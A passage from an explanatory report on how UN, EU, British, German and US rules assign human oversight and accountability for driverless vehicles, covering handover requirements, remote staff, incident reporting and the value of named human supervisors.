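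NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that under the 1998 treaty, each country has to start its own process and may decline in writing. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that Canada's provinces will also have to deal with licensing, liability, insurance and traffic law. A global standard for building vehicles still leaves many questions about human responsibility to national law.

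The two texts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on three things, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026):

- a safety management system, which is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks from design to daily operation
- a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough
- monitoring and reporting once vehicles are on the road

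This makes sense for software that changes every few weeks and meets situations no test track could reproduce. It also makes approval depend heavily on how well officials can question a company's argument. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, doubts that any country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in such depth. The alliance would prefer less review before vehicles go on sale, but its point about capacity deserves an answer, because approval adds little assurance if officials can't follow the safety case.

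The alliance's letter to NHTSA quotes the January 2026 draft paragraph by paragraph. The draft required a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", which is almost the British phrase. The alliance objects that nobody has defined a measurable baseline for this. It also objects to a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because some crashes are unavoidable. That objection seems weaker, since a vehicle can be unable to avoid a crash without having caused it.

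One draft provision, which would have applied directly to Cruise's crash, required a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a "road safety agent" directed it to move. The alliance complains that an agent may take a long time to arrive in some places, but a car that blocks a rural road for an hour does much less harm than one that drives off with a person underneath.

### How the UN rules treat drivers and remote staff

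The UN rules distinguish features that need a fallback user, who must take over on request, from features that don't. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) explains that the vehicle must verify the fallback user's readiness before handing over control, and must bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds. The January draft required the system to keep checking that the user was awake and correctly seated, but neither check shows that the user understands the situation.

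Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed stronger handover rules in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The user would have to respond appropriately before the handover was complete. The system would reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and could increase it again if the vehicle responded unsafely. It would stop the handover if the user was not properly engaged when the time ran out.

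The sponsors also want to correct text that could imply a system must start handing over control whenever a user asks, even if the user isn't fit to drive. For systems that don't need a fallback user, their change would make clear that the vehicle may refuse, as SAE International's Level 4 definition already allows. These proposals are for a later version and are not requirements of Regulation 185.

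Remote staff get much less attention. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) counts 19 mentions of remote functions in the regulation, which defines only "remote termination", when someone disables the system from a distance. The drafters could not agree on definitions for the rest. A proposed guidance note in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would clarify that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both mean that the system needs help with a tactical decision but still does all the driving itself.

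In October 2026 the UK proposed dividing remote work into termination, fleet management, assistance and driving, and suggested possible requirements for how a vehicle should behave when the support it expects doesn't arrive. Such a requirement would address the San Francisco blackout more directly than defining types of remote work would. For example, a regulator could ask a company to show what its fleet does when 800 cars request help and only 200 get an answer within a minute.

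The January draft defined "significant" and "critical" occurrences for reporting after deployment, with thresholds such as an injury that needs medical attention or a vehicle that has to be towed. The alliance warns that someone buying a bandage at a pharmacy could trigger a report. Too many trivial reports could hide the serious ones. The thresholds could also miss incidents that cities would need to know about. For example, a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes may not injure its own passengers or need a tow truck.

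China is writing a more detailed national regulation based on the UN text. Work on the UN rules continues, and Japan has asked how regulators should treat end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model perceives the scene and decides what to do. Investigators may be unable to reconstruct why such a model acted as it did, in which case a safety case would have to rely more on how the vehicle behaves than on an explanation of its decisions.

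### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act is probably the best-known legal rule on human oversight. It requires providers to design each high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

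Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, doesn't apply directly to software that drives a car. Article 2 exempts products covered by EU vehicle-approval law from most of the duties for high-risk systems. Instead, the European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules. This is weaker than requiring vehicles to comply with them, so a passenger couldn't challenge a robotaxi under Article 14 simply because nobody on board can reverse its decisions. AI that manages road traffic can itself be a high-risk system, so Article 14 could apply to a city's traffic-control software but not to the cars it directs.

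The exemption is sensible. A stop button works well for a system that scores loan applications, because the applicant can wait. But a car at 100 km/h has to keep driving until it finds a safe place to stop, and a person who overrides its steering at the last moment may cause a crash. Vehicle rules can specify when an override should take effect and what the vehicle must do next, but they have to do so in more detail than a general principle of human oversight provides.

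The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's main rules for approving driverless systems. It allows for a remote intervention operator where a vehicle's safety concept relies on one. Under the definition quoted in DGITM's *Remote intervention* (2024), a French ministry paper, this person may carry out the tasks of an on-board operator if it is safe to do so, but may not drive the vehicle. Germany, by contrast, requires a remote human. A 2026 amendment by the European Commission extended the EU rules to more kinds of vehicle and brought them closer to the UN framework.

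Who pays after a crash depends mostly on national traffic law, not on the vehicle's approval. But for products sold from 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules expressly treat software as a product. This should make it easier for an injured person to claim against a software developer.

### Federal law in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal scheme for approving driverless vehicles, and states such as California and Texas hold much of the authority over their operation. The House of Representatives passed a SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate did not. A House bill of the same name, introduced in 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and limit what states can regulate. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which it can't fine companies for ignoring. The update may include chapters on remote assistance and emergency responders,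 and NHTSA plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027.

### A named human or an accountable company

The rules answer the five questions quite differently:

| | Germany, driverless vehicles | Great Britain | UN Regulation 185 | EU vehicle approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be reachable | A technical supervisor | A user-in-charge or a licensed operator | A fallback user, if the feature needs one | An operator, if the safety concept needs one |
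| What they may order | Deactivate; approve a manoeuvre | User may take over; secondary rules cover operators | User may take over; remote powers mostly undefined | An on-board operator's tasks, but not remote driving |
| When the vehicle may refuse | If a manoeuvre would endanger people | Left to detailed requirements | If the user isn't ready to take over | If the remote task isn't safe |
| Who is liable | Keeper first; supervisor if at fault | Insurer first; company answers for the driving | National law decides | Mostly national law |
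| What to record or disclose | Supervisor's interventions, crashes and near-crashes | Safety information, with criminal penalties | Safety-related events and reportable occurrences | Safety-related events and in-service reports |

The best argument for requiring a named human is that some decisions need someone with the authority to make an exception. Engineers can't list every reason for crossing a solid line, and a company's general promise of safety doesn't help a passenger stranded on a ring road. A legal duty to supervise also prevents a company from eliminating its remote staff to save money. In terms of meaningful human control, the duty identifies a person who is supposed to understand the vehicle and answer for what it does.

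The argument for requiring a safety result is that a supervisor can't prevent some failures. No supervisor could have reacted in time to keep the Cruise car from moving off, or corrected the software that drove Waymos past school buses. The company controls the software, the operating area and the number of staff, so it should answer for all of them. It can then use people where they reduce risk and leave them out where they would only add delay. If a better vehicle no longer needs human approval at dark traffic signals, the company can change its procedure without waiting for parliament to redefine the supervisor's job.

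But a safety result is hard to prove in advance. If careful and competent drivers have 4 fatal crashes per billion miles, a company would need about 750 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its automated vehicle does at least as well. That is nearly six times the driverless distance that Waymo reported to Senator Markey. Regulators therefore must accept indirect evidence, such as simulations, minor crashes and safety cases, most of which comes from the company. An accountable company can also leave the market, as Cruise did, or go bankrupt.

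The main objection to requiring a named human supervisor is that the job may be a formality. If a supervisor oversees 40 vehicles and each proposes one manoeuvre an hour, the supervisor must make a decision every 90 seconds. If 199 out of 200 proposals are sound, a bad one arrives about once every five hours, and by then the supervisor may be approving them by habit. The legal requirement for a natural person would still be met, but that person would add little beyond a delay and someone to hold responsible.

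German regulators could check whether this is happening. The stored records of interventions should show how often supervisors approve manoeuvres, and regulators could compare these records with the vehicles' proposals to find how often supervisors refuse. A very low refusal rate might mean that the vehicles propose good manoeuvres or that supervisors aren't really checking them. To distinguish the two, a regulator could require companies to mix simulated bad proposals into supervisors' normal work. A supervisor who catches 95 out of 100 is doing useful work, but at 10 out of 100 the role serves mainly to meet the legal requirement.
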